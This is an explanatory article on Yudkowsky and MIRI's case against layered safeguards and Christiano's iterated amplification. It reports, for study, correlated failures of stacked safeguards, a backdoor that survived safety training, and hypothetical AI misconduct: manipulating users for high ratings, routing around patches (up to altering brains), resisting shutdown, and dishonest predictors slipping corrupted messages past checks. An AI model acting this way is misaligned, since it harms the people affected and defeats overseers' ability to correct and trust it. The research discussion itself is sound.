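# Yudkowsky and MIRI's case against layered safeguards and amplification schemes

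## The two approaches and what Yudkowsky wrote about them

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, best known for arguing that machines much more capable than people would probably kill everyone. In 2000 he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It took its present name in 2013, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on MIRI. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and describes itself as the first organization to work on the alignment of superintelligent AI as a technical problem.

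Yudkowsky and MIRI reject two popular ideas for making superhuman AI safe. One is to surround an AI system with several imperfect safeguards and trust that they will not all fail at once. The other, which the researcher Paul Christiano developed, is to start with a weak system that already behaves well and build it up in stages into a strong one. Yudkowsky thinks neither will work unless people understand why the finished system is safe.

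The machines in question are artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, which can reason across domains about as widely as people do, or more widely. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its builders intend, at minimum without killing people. Christiano uses the word a little differently. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, he called a system aligned if it is trying to do what people want, so an aligned system can still make mistakes.

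Part of the difficulty is that engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing out the behavior they want. They choose a loss function, a formula that scores how far the model's output is from the desired output, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the score. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a numerical reward for its actions, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. In both cases, training reinforces whatever improves the score, which is often a stand-in for what people care about. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and may track real benefit to people quite well. But a system that maximizes it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

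### Defense in depth

Defense in depth means relying on several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Safety engineers often compare the safeguards to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, which has a straight path through it only where the holes in every slice line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time but together substantially reduce the risk of infection.

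Dung and Mai (2025) give a numerical example of layered safeguards in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. A single technique that fails one time in a hundred leaves a risk of 0.01. Ten much worse techniques, each failing one time in ten, leave a risk of 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, if their failures are independent and disaster requires all ten to fail together. This is a hundred million times lower than the risk with the single technique. The whole gain depends on the failures being independent, which Yudkowsky doubts.

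For AI, the layers might include training on human ratings, controls on training data, monitoring of what the system does, and interpretability tools, which researchers use to try to understand a model's internal workings. Dung and Mai report that Google DeepMind appeals to this layered approach in its plans against misuse, that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles, and that the researcher Neel Nanda defends interpretability as one layer among several. They support the approach themselves because they think no known technique is dependable enough to prevent a catastrophe alone, and a single perfect solution may never come.

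### Iterated amplification

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes the trade-off behind Christiano's proposal. Reinforcement learning on broad outcomes can find strategies that no person would have thought of, some of which may score well but be disastrous. A system trained to imitate a person carries much less of that risk, but it can do little that the person could not. Christiano wanted a system that keeps the relative safety of imitation but becomes far more capable than any human.

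Cotra compares the method with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. A neural network predicted good moves, and a slower search used many of those predictions to look ahead and find better ones. Further training then trained the network to predict the search's choice directly, and the cycle repeated with the improved network. In Christiano's scheme, a human directing copies of an AI system replaces the search.

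Call the human H and the AI system after n rounds A[n]. H receives a question, splits it into smaller questions, hands those to copies of A[n], and combines their answers. The human and the copies together form the amplified system, Amplify(H, A[n]). It is slow and expensive, but it should answer better than any single copy. Then comes distillation: training one faster model to reproduce what the amplified system does. That model is the next agent. Stuart Armstrong, who criticized the scheme in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, states the rule in essentially this form:

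A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H then goes back to work with copies of A[n+1], so a human stays in the loop at every round.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of deciding which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. A snap judgment may be far from the best one, and waiting to see how a real system performs takes about ten years. So H asks one copy of the agent which design is more useful, another which costs less, and a third what might go wrong with each. Suppose they answer that the first design serves more people, the second is cheaper, and the first would disrupt the city center during construction. H weighs these answers and decides. The original question and H's decision become a training example for the next agent, which learns to give that kind of answer in one step. In a later round, a copy can already compare total costs, so H can ask something harder,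 while the cost question itself is split into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city.

The standard for a good transit system comes only from how H divides the question and weighs the replies, not from an outside formula that scores the answer. Christiano and colleagues want the agent to learn these value judgments at the same time as the skill.

Ability can grow quickly under this rule. A commenter on Cotra's post calculates that if A[0] is useless and H consults two copies in every round, A[n] ends up imitating a group of 2ⁿ − 1 humans, which is more than a thousand after ten rounds. Christiano and colleagues point out that even if ten agents together do only ten percent better than one, the single agent can still learn from the amplified system. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020), then a research fellow at MIRI,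 describes the theoretical limit of the imitation version as a massive tree of humans who consult one another.

The argument that alignment should survive is by induction. Suppose A[n] is aligned. In amplification, each copy still acts as a human assistant would, and a human decides how to use the results, so the larger system should be aligned too. In distillation, the new model learns by a narrow method, such as imitation, that should add no behavior of its own, so A[n+1] should also be aligned. Cotra presents both steps as hopes, and lists them as conditions that the scheme needs and that nobody had yet secured. She adds a third condition, that at least some people can solve arbitrarily hard problems by delegation, given enough time, memory and assistants. Yudkowsky's objection that a whole made of aligned parts may not be aligned applies mainly to amplification.

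In small experiments in 2018, Christiano and colleagues trained an agent on five artificial tasks. One was to work out where a given item lands after the same shuffle of 64 items is applied many times. A hand-coded program split the questions in place of a human. The agent learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. So the loop can run and improve without an outside score. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they left open whether people can split messy real questions, and none of the five tasks gave the agent an opportunity to be misaligned.

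### Four texts, 2017 to 2022

Yudkowsky made his case in several different forms, starting with two fictional dialogues published on consecutive days in November 2017. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a philanthropist named Amber asks a computer security professional named Coral why secure software is so hard to write, and partway through Yudkowsky steps out of character to apply the answer to AGI. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Amber returns to ask about wholly new kinds of system under optimization pressure, meaning a systematic search that selects for particular outcomes, whether or not anyone is hostile. Most of the conversation is about passwords, email and similar topics, so readers have to judge how far the lesson applies to AI.

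In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a direct critique of Christiano's amplification scheme, which appeared with Christiano's replies between its paragraphs. Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking his own misreading of the proposal. He also praised Christiano's thinking and recommended that donors give him as much money as he could use.

The third text is a set of chat transcripts from late 2021, which MIRI describes as deliberately raw and largely unedited. In the first, Yudkowsky debates the AI researcher Richard Ngo on how hard alignment is. Christiano, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and others join later. Rob Bensinger edited the series and posted it as *2021 MIRI Conversations*, with the last installments in 2022. Yudkowsky had grown much gloomier by late 2021. In MIRI's summary of a September 2021 discussion, he calls the situation "incredibly grim" and says he has no promising research ideas likely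 to change it.

The last is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, which he posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 5 June 2022. It is a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He introduces it as a poorly organized set of rants that he published because the alternative was to publish nothing.

### The claim and its limits

Across these texts, Yudkowsky asks for an explanation of a system's safety that would hold even in situations its builders did not foresee. Neither a record of good behavior nor a large number of precautions satisfies him. MIRI tried to supply some of the missing theory through its own research. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) proposed studying idealized reasoning agents before anyone knew what a real AGI would look like. Their topics include how such an agent should make decisions and handle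 uncertainty about the consequences of what it already knows.

Near the start of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one decisive task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He is not asking for mathematical proof, as readers sometimes assume, or for certainty or a perfect match with human values. He thinks nearly all the difficulty is in getting the chance that everyone dies below near-certainty, and that a little more effort would then probably bring it under five percent.

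Yudkowsky does not call the problem impossible. He writes that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to a change in a small component of neural networks. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, a complicated function that passed training signals badly through many layers. Researchers eventually adopted a far simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and it worked much better. Safe designs may turn out to be just as simple, but people still have to find them. Yudkowsky expects that they will have to get the design right on the first critical try, meaning the first time they run a system able to kill everyone if misaligned, because they could not correct a mistake afterward.

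Yudkowsky also accepts backups. In MIRI's first dialogue, Coral says that extra lines of defense can be wise if they don't make the system harder to understand and there is one main defense that should hold by itself. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he doesn't mind which method is used, as long as there is "justifiable cause to believe" that the system will leave survivors. He therefore objects to layers and amplification because he predicts that neither will provide such cause, and showing that one of them did would meet his standard.

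### Why a weak, safe system is not enough

Developers could avoid much of this danger by building only systems too weak to do great harm. Yudkowsky grants that such systems can be safe, as a sponge is safe. But in *AGI Ruin* he guesses that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, and that the number will keep rising as computers and algorithms improve. If the careful developers all hold back, they only delay the danger, unless progress in hardware and software stops worldwide, which MIRI now urges.

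A pivotal act is a use of AGI large enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. MIRI calls it a "pivotal use" in a later edition of the list. Yudkowsky's standard example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI systems. He does not advocate this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of the power required and to test whether a safety proposal could align a system able to do it. In his experience, many clever proposals fail this test because the resulting system would be too weak or, if it were strong enough, would no longer be easy to align.

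He also denies that any "pivotal weak act" exists, meaning one that an AI system too weak to be dangerous could perform. If ordinary human ability were enough, people could do it now without AI. They cannot, because the rivals they would have to stop are about as capable as they are. The system must therefore work out things its operators could not, and he argues that a system able to do that is no longer weak enough to be safe.

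The early rounds of amplification promise AI systems that might add speed and numbers without adding much insight, and it is not obvious that this could never make a decisive difference. In the 2021 conversations, as MIRI summarizes them, Ngo expected narrow systems to become superhuman at many kinds of scientific research and was hopeful about training them on bounded tasks with human feedback. Christiano's account does not center on one decisive act. He told Filan that he expects people to hand more and more work to AI systems, with perhaps one to five years between systems that double human productivity and systems that make human labor obsolete. He guessed that Yudkowsky would put a good chance on that gap being a single month. If Christiano is right, moderately capable aligned systems might have time to help contain the stronger ones that follow. Yudkowsky thinks we can't count on such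 an interval, and that the first system worth building could already kill everyone. He compares that system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down.

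## Why stacked safeguards are said to fail together

The arithmetic in favor of layered safeguards works only if the layers fail independently. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), if layer i misses an attack with probability mᵢ, the attack gets past n independent layers with probability m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ. Yudkowsky's two dialogues from 2017 give reasons to think the true probability can be far higher than this product.

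### How a search finds rare failures

In MIRI's first dialogue, Coral imagines a program that takes in one kilobyte of data at a time. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so there are roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the program do something its designer did not intend, that is only one in every 10²³⁰⁰. A computer that tried a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program and is looking for a bad input may well find one. So a program can pass every random test that anyone has time to run and still break when something searches for its weak points.

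Amber takes this as a point about clever enemies, but Coral replies that an enemy's intelligence matters only if the program has some bad behaviors. If it does, optimization pressure from any source is dangerous, whether or not there is an enemy. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI system will be another source of that pressure, because it will search a huge range of plans for the ones that score best, and some of those will be plans nobody pictured.

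In 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope objected that training a model is not like defending a computer. A security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training method that gives an AI system decent values 99 percent of the time does not lose its effectiveness this way, because no adversary in the training process is working to defeat it. Pope accepted that some users try to trick finished models, and that a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. But that AI does not yet exist when people are deciding how to train it, and he saw no reason to treat their work as a contest with it. He added that security thinking would be a terrible guide to raising children with good values.

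A commenter replied that training may be neutral but is still a search through possible programs for one that scores well on the loss function and the training data, and that program may be able to think about its own situation. The commenter expected most choices of loss function and data to lead to a misaligned system, and concluded that people need to look for flaws before they train anything. Pope agreed that security thinking is appropriate once a misaligned system exists, but believed that researchers had already made great progress in getting models to generalize from limited instructions as people intend.

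Pope seems right that training does not adapt to defeat a method. A method that worked 99 percent of the time would easily meet Yudkowsky's standard, since he would accept a chance of catastrophe just under 50 percent. They disagree about whether any known method would work that often on a system much more capable than people.

### Why layers share causes of failure

Amber suggests protecting a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the computer, so that a thief has to steal two things. Coral asks why she doesn't encrypt the key as well, and keep going until there are seven keys in seven hiding places. Amber feels that this is silly but can't explain why. Coral says the chance of getting the seventh key depends on whether the thief already has the first two. An intruder who has two keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk, which also holds the other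 five. The extra code might even contain the bug that let the intruder in, in which case adding layers made the system weaker.

Coral's other example is an amateur who invents twenty codes and applies them one after another, confident that they cannot all be breakable. She says that an intern at the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, would break all twenty in an afternoon. The same person invented every code, so they probably share the weaknesses that person did not know how to avoid.

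An invented example shows how much a shared cause can matter. Three layers each fail 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time. But if half of each layer's failures come from one common cause, which occurs 5 percent of the time and disables all three, they fail together just over 5 percent of the time, about fifty times as often. Adding more layers with the same weakness would barely change that rate.

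*SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework of safeguards for generative AI, includes a general result of this kind. Let γ be the probability of a common cause of failure across the layers. As the layers' separate miss rates approach zero, the joint failure rate that the framework can guarantee falls only to γ. To lower it further, developers have to reduce γ itself, for instance by using layers from different vendors, trained on different data.

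There is good evidence that separately built systems make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson on programs that people had written independently to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Nogueira and colleagues found the same pattern in code that twelve AI models wrote for 224 problems. A majority vote among five of the programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. The paper also cites research that found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favors models similar to itself. Both results count against plans in which one AI system checks another.

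Layers can also miss the same cases without sharing a flaw, because some cases are hard for every layer. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven stacked safeguards around one language model. In all fifteen pairs that the researchers could measure, the two layers tended to miss the same cases, but nearly all of this correlation disappeared when they compared cases of similar difficulty. Such overlap might be tolerable in ordinary use, because hard cases may be rare. It is less reassuring if a capable system is searching for plans that get through, because those plans would be among the hard cases.

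These studies concern software errors and filters against misuse. For alignment, Dung and Mai examined seven techniques, including training on human ratings, debate between AI systems and iterated amplification, and asked which of seven general conditions might make each one fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capability and developers' unwillingness to accept the added expense or loss of performance that safety requires. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure conditions, though with notable variation. This is a theoretical judgment, and two techniques that share a condition will not necessarily both fail when it arises.

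They also cite a case in which several techniques failed together. In a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, a model had a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appeared only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Training on human ratings, on examples of good answers, and against adversarial prompts could not reliably remove it, even in combination. All three techniques give the model more training, so they share an obvious weakness. The experiment does not show that a very different safeguard, such as examining the model's internal workings, would also have missed the backdoor.

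### What should hold the weight

Yudkowsky calls imagining attacks and blocking each one "ordinary paranoia". What he calls security mindset adds the habit of removing assumptions that a system's safety depends on. Amber's hidden keys all depend on the assumption that no intruder can read certain parts of the disk. The standard solution is to store a one-way hash of each password, a string that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to turn back into it. At each login, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored string. The computer doesn't store the passwords themselves, so someone who reads the file still does not have them.

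A system's safety-story is the chain of factual assumptions and reasoning that explains why the system is safe. Yudkowsky wants it to be short, with plain facts as its assumptions. "Nobody can guess the password" only restates the hope. Coral replaces it with the claims that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which means roughly 10¹⁵ equally likely possibilities, and that no attacker makes more than a trillion guesses. Together they imply about a one in a thousand chance of guessing a given password. The second claim rests on further ones. If the system allows one guess per second on each connection, and an attacker keeps up 300,000 connections for a month, the total is about 780 billion guesses. People can check each of these claims and may find one they don't believe.

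A deep defense is general and simplifies the explanation of why a system is safe. A shallow defense blocks one imagined attack, as when a website requires a capital letter and a digit in every password. Coral thinks shallow defenses are often worth having, but that people should not rely mainly on them.

Yudkowsky applies this to AI in the same dialogue. He had once discussed with someone how to stop an AI system from improving itself too far overnight while unattended, and the other person thought such fast improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that the design should not depend on that guess. The system could measure its own improvement and pause after a set amount until a programmer had checked it. This would be just as safe if the improvement took a millisecond. For similar reasons, he prefers a list of methods that operators have approved to a list of forbidden ones. He also thinks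 that an AGI should never run a search that would hurt people if it succeeded, even if its builders are confident that it will find nothing.

Yudkowsky gives only a template for an AGI safety-story, in which training on loss function L can reach only those networks in a region Q that have properties P, and no network with those properties works out how to kill its programmers. He does not specify L, Q or P, and he says that even this wording needs more work. Trained networks have no known equivalent of password hashing, so for now his standard is more useful for rejecting designs than for choosing one.

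Coral objects only to layers of weak safeguards with no strong one behind them, and her own design has more than one layer. Besides hashing the passwords, she would restrict access to the file in case someone has secretly broken the hash function. She would also add a salt, random data combined with each password before hashing, in case a user has chosen a weak password.

Defenders of layering doubt that anyone can build such a wall. Dung and Mai point out that no single technique can be arbitrarily reliable, because every technique depends on people who make mistakes and hardware that breaks. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, argues for layers using the example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator where redundancy, testing and automatic shutoffs make safety depend less on the untested assumption that every component will keep working normally.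 Good layers can therefore remove an assumption, as Yudkowsky asks a deep defense to do.

But layers can also share an unnoticed assumption. In September 2008 an electrical fault at the collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a rate well above the worst case in an earlier risk analysis. Any precaution designed for that worst case would have been inadequate for the same reason. The engineers then revised the analysis and the protections.

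Some readers of the dialogues rejected the sharp line between ordinary paranoia and security mindset. One, who had taken a computer security course, thought the two lay on a continuum because the exam scores had a single peak, and an ability that people either have or lack should have produced two. Coral grants that the categories may be fuzzy. In the comments on MIRI's second dialogue, someone who had discussed the essay with Yudkowsky in advance defended him but conceded that he had given little evidence that the skill is often impossible to teach. That weakens his claims about who can do this work, but not the argument that safeguards with a shared weakness fail together, like the seven keys stored on one disk.

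The same critic thought that Coral exaggerated the difficulty of building secure systems. Coral says that every part of a system exposed to attackers must be robust, along with everything those parts interact with. The critic's counterexample was Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate compartments. To a first approximation, its developers need to perfect only the hypervisor, the software that keeps the compartments apart. The reply on MIRI's side was that this sounded like ordinary MIRI research, and that corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to be corrected or shut down, is a similar attempt to make the problem easier. Another commenter noted that Qubes had security as a main goal from the beginning, gave up some speed and convenience for it, and cannot protect data from a flaw in the program that handles the data. Qubes shows that good isolation makes security more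 tractable. It also fits Yudkowsky's advice fairly well, since its security depends mostly on one component that people can study closely.

### Patches and the nearest unblocked strategy

A patch is a fix aimed at one observed or imagined bad behavior. *Patch resistance*, an article about AI alignment on the website Arbital, calls a problem "patch-resistant" if simple fixes only move it elsewhere. Such a problem may still have a solution.

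Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes one way this can happen. If a patch rules out the option a search favors, the search is likely to choose the most similar option the patch doesn't cover. The page's main example is an AI system whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a 100-point penalty. It switches to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official list, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalize forcing any mind-altering drug on people, then penalize doing so through other machines, and it plans to pay humans to do it. When they block that too, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. They add one more penalty, and it goes back to helping with the garbage. Later, when the programmers can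 no longer edit it, it discovers that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

The system has a utility function Uᵢ, which scores outcomes, and its best available option is Xᵢ. The programmers dislike Xᵢ and add a penalty Pᵢ, which gives a new function Uᵢ₊₁. After each such patch, behavior looks fine and the programmers have no sign that anything is still wrong, until the system becomes capable enough to consider new options. Its new optimum, Xᵢ₊₁, resembles Xᵢ but is just different enough to avoid the penalty.

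The pattern depends on three conditions. The system must search for whatever best meets some criterion. The range of options must be too rich for people to list everything similar to X, unlike in tic-tac-toe. And people must be unable to state exactly what they want, unlike in chess, where the rules define a win. Where these conditions hold, something like the pattern does occur. Businesses often respond to a new law with a practice that barely complies with it. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of Eurisko, an AI program by Douglas Lenat that generated strategies for a naval wargame. Several times it found a strategy close to one that a rule change had blocked.

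Christiano found the concern sensible but doubted that it would arise much in practice. He thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximizes X with a makeshift penalty for bad ways of getting X, because such a design looks hopeless from the start. He took the example as an argument against giving AI systems explicit, directly defined goals. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced systems will maximize anything over a rich range of options. Christiano favored agents that choose actions their overseer would approve of, and Yudkowsky bet that these would turn out to maximize too, once someone worked out the design in detail.

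A system might also avoid this problem by learning the general rule behind the patches. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase, then a blue one after its owner forbids breaking white ones, and so on. From enough examples, it might infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. With more varied examples, it might infer rules that nobody had given it, such as not imprisoning small children. One commenter pointed out that a child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking other vases is allowed, and saw no reason why an AI system of human ability would. Another noted that neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones. That helps when the simple rule is the right one, but if people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits everything it has seen may be "get the button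 pressed."

Some cases look harder than the vase example. Thornley (2024) proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. According to *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI researchers could predict how patches for this problem would go wrong and looked for a less shallow solution, which was much harder to find than they expected.

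### The logistic success curve

In MIRI's second dialogue, Amber has invested in a company that makes trading drones, whose head, Mr. Topaz, has barely thought about security. She hopes that some advice could raise the chance of a secure product from zero to ten percent. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that makes success five times as likely only brings them to 200,000 to 1, which raises his chance from 0.0001 percent to 0.0005 percent.

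If the odds against success are r to 1, the probability of success is 1/(1 + r). Plotting this probability against the logarithm of the odds gives the S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a project's chance of success from 15 percent to about 47 percent, and Coral herself says that improvements are well worth seeking in that range. An extra safeguard on an AI system might therefore be almost useless or very valuable, depending on how likely the system was to be safe without it. The curve doesn't determine that starting probability, so Yudkowsky's low estimate for AGI has to come from his other arguments.

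One commenter thought Coral's odds were themselves careless, and asked whether she could make a million predictions like the one about Topaz and be wrong only once. The same commenter pointed out that PayPal's founders did not foresee having to deal with fraud, yet the company succeeded largely because it became good at fighting it. Another questioned whether lax security is usually a mistake, since banks live with a steady level of fraud, which seems reasonable because the losses are a tiny share of their costs. Coral concedes that fixing bugs as they appear is sensible when a failure can't destroy anything important. PayPal and the banks could survive their early mistakes and learn from them, but Yudkowsky does not expect the builders of the first dangerous AGI to have that chance.

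## Why combining aligned parts may not give an aligned whole

Christiano's amplification scheme does not depend on several safeguards failing independently, so Yudkowsky argued against it on different grounds in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with the description of them, but he was much more hopeful about solving them.

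### Good people running a program they do not understand

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks only English but produces replies in Chinese by following written instructions. Searle took this to show that following a program is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky thinks instead that the man and his instructions could together understand Chinese, even though the man does not. On this view, the man would have no influence over what the whole system said. If it ordered dinner, he could not make it order the dishes he likes. In the same way, a large group of good people could carry out the steps of a harmful AI program without any of them knowing they were doing so.

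Christiano once described his scheme to Yudkowsky as people who each live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, none of them seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He thinks agents can apply their values only to what they understand, so letting these people break the rules when something looks wrong would not help much if they can't tell whether the larger calculation serves good or evil.

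Christiano replied that he was not assuming that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures. He wants to build weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing such optimization, and repeat. One commenter accused him of deluding himself, arguing that even ordinary people often pursue their own ends when they act for someone else. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove the pressure and had not claimed to have done so. He thought it could return if people inside the system deliberately used dangerous search methods to stay competitive, if ideas that are good at spreading took over, or if a worker sometimes started to pursue a harmful goal.

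Another commenter compared the scheme to a company, which can do things no employee could do alone and is usually only moderately misaligned. The executives have a rough view of the whole, so a hierarchy may be safer than Yudkowsky's bureaucracy. But executives can understand a company's plans partly because other humans made them, and a superhuman system's plans might be much harder to understand.

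### What short-lived agents can work out

Yudkowsky also doubted that such a group could become very capable. His test case was Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses how the slope of the loss function changes without computing the Hessian, the huge table of second derivatives. If each agent starts the day knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening, and then stops running, Yudkowsky did not see how any number of them could invent a method that takes calculus to understand. They might follow instructions that happened to carry out the reasoning, but then they would be like a dog trained to operate a computer, and their good values would have no effect on the result.

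Yudkowsky thought the comparison with Go-playing programs was misleading because the rules of Go provide an outside standard for who has won. Amplification has no such standard, so it can get only as far as the original agents would by thinking for longer. He accepted that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, but was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent the wheel. Christiano agreed about the limit, but expected that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He proposed finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and testing them.

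One commenter, trying to locate the disagreement more exactly, thought that large teams of scientists who work for a week each could plausibly reproduce any human intellectual progress, but that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could not match a single scientist with a week. A week is long enough to learn what earlier workers discovered and add to it. Nobody could learn it in ten minutes, so the knowledge would exist only in the pattern of messages. The workers would be "human transistors" in a machine, and nobody could check the machine's thinking.

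A defender of the scheme replied that people can divide knowledge as well as work. If, under some theory, the world satisfies conditions A and B, one person can handle A and another B. People can divide anything they can write down formally, including calculus, in this way. Creative insight is harder to divide. A group could replace it by trying many random ideas and evaluating each one, but the search might turn up an idea that fools the evaluators. The defender hoped that evaluating ideas securely would be easier, and that the group could divide that task too. Someone else objected that a scientist might need the whole week to digest what had happened so far, and then vanish before adding anything.

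### X and only X

Christiano's use of imitation interested Yudkowsky most, because exact imitation would avoid what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers want a program with property X, solving a Rubik's Cube. They can easily train for X by running each candidate program, checking whether it solves the cube and counting its moves. But a program might solve every cube and also do something else, Y, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals. A test for X does not reveal Y, and there are countless other possible Ys, so nobody can write a simple score for "solves the cube and does nothing else". A careless team can start training on the score for X immediately. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that difficulties of this general kind would add two years to a careful team's work.

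An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have only that person's properties, so it would have no hidden Y. But imitating something exactly is usually harder than outperforming it. Building a program that beats the Japanese Go master Shusaku is easier than building one that plays so much like him that a scholar can't tell the difference. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine able to imitate a human exactly would have to be a superintelligence, and that the developers would need it before they had any way to align it.

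How far an inexact imitation can be trusted depends largely on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would still mostly trust a copy of Christiano known to differ only in being five IQ points less intelligent. If all anyone knows is that people can't tell the copy from the original, he thinks the protection is gone, because the copy could have any harmful property that people can't detect.

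Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible and said he did not rely on it. He proposed informed oversight, in which a smarter system, produced by amplification, checks a weaker one and has some access to its reasoning. For example, the weaker system might share its internal numbers with a model that explains what the weaker system is doing. He also wanted techniques for improving worst-case performance, which would find the situations where a system is most likely to behave badly, or give people enough proof or understanding to rule such behavior out. An imperfect copy might then make many mistakes without pursuing anything harmful. Christiano considered both problems hard, and said he would be largely convinced that he was doomed if someone showed that either was impossible.

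In a later discussion, Christiano argued that language models had made Yudkowsky's doubts about imitation look much worse than they did in 2018. The models imitate people inexactly, yet they do useful work and broadly agree with people about what one should do. His opponent, who took MIRI's side, was not persuaded, because MIRI had never thought the main difficulty would be getting sensible answers to ethical questions. Useful imitation seems to have been easier than Yudkowsky expected. This is weaker evidence about X-and-only-X, since a model can give good answers and still have properties nobody has noticed.

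### Sorting honest predictors from dishonest ones

Developers might have to use powerful predictors they do not trust to produce their imitations of human workers. As Yudkowsky understood an earlier version of the plan, developers would train a million predictors, varied enough that at least one would honestly predict what a human worker would write. When the predictors disagreed, the developers would ask a real human and discard the predictors that had predicted badly.

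Yudkowsky tried to estimate how many human samples this would take. Suppose the whole bureaucracy sends 10¹⁵ messages, and corrupting 10⁹ of them is enough to control the output. A dishonest predictor then needs to corrupt only one message in a million. It can move one millionth of its probability from genuine messages to corrupted ones, so it gives each genuine message (1 − 10⁻⁶) times the probability that an honest predictor gives it. After N samples from real humans, its odds relative to the honest predictor have changed by a factor of

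(1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ ≈ e^(−N/1,000,000)

A million samples therefore reduce the odds only to 1/e of what they were, or about 37 percent. Reaching odds of 1000 to 1 against the dishonest predictor takes 1,000,000 × ln 1000 samples, or about seven million. Yudkowsky doubled this to 14 million because some predictors would get lucky. If a million of them bet on ten coin flips, about a thousand will guess every flip correctly and gain an advantage of roughly 1000 to 1, which the developers must also overcome. Each sample is a day of one person's thought, so 14 million samples would take about 38,000 years of human work. Yudkowsky suspected that developers might need that many for each bad predictor, though he added in a note that he might have found a more efficient way.

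Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a small fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough. But he had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors, partly because a million might be too few, and now preferred verification and tools for seeing what a model is doing. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would make a method useless, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much. So Yudkowsky's calculation counts against a method that Christiano had mostly abandoned, though Christiano still needed a replacement.

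### The verdict, and the reply that small steps are enough

Yudkowsky listed what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in the scheme:

- AI systems able to learn the imitations arrive before some other AI ends the world.
- The imitations stay good despite their imperfections, even when later ones imitate whole groups of earlier ones.
- Together they are capable of a pivotal act, and the alignment of the parts really does control what the whole does.
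- Developers can either trust one powerful predictor or sort honest predictors from dishonest ones cheaply, perhaps with a hundred trusted people and a slowdown closer to twentyfold than a millionfold.

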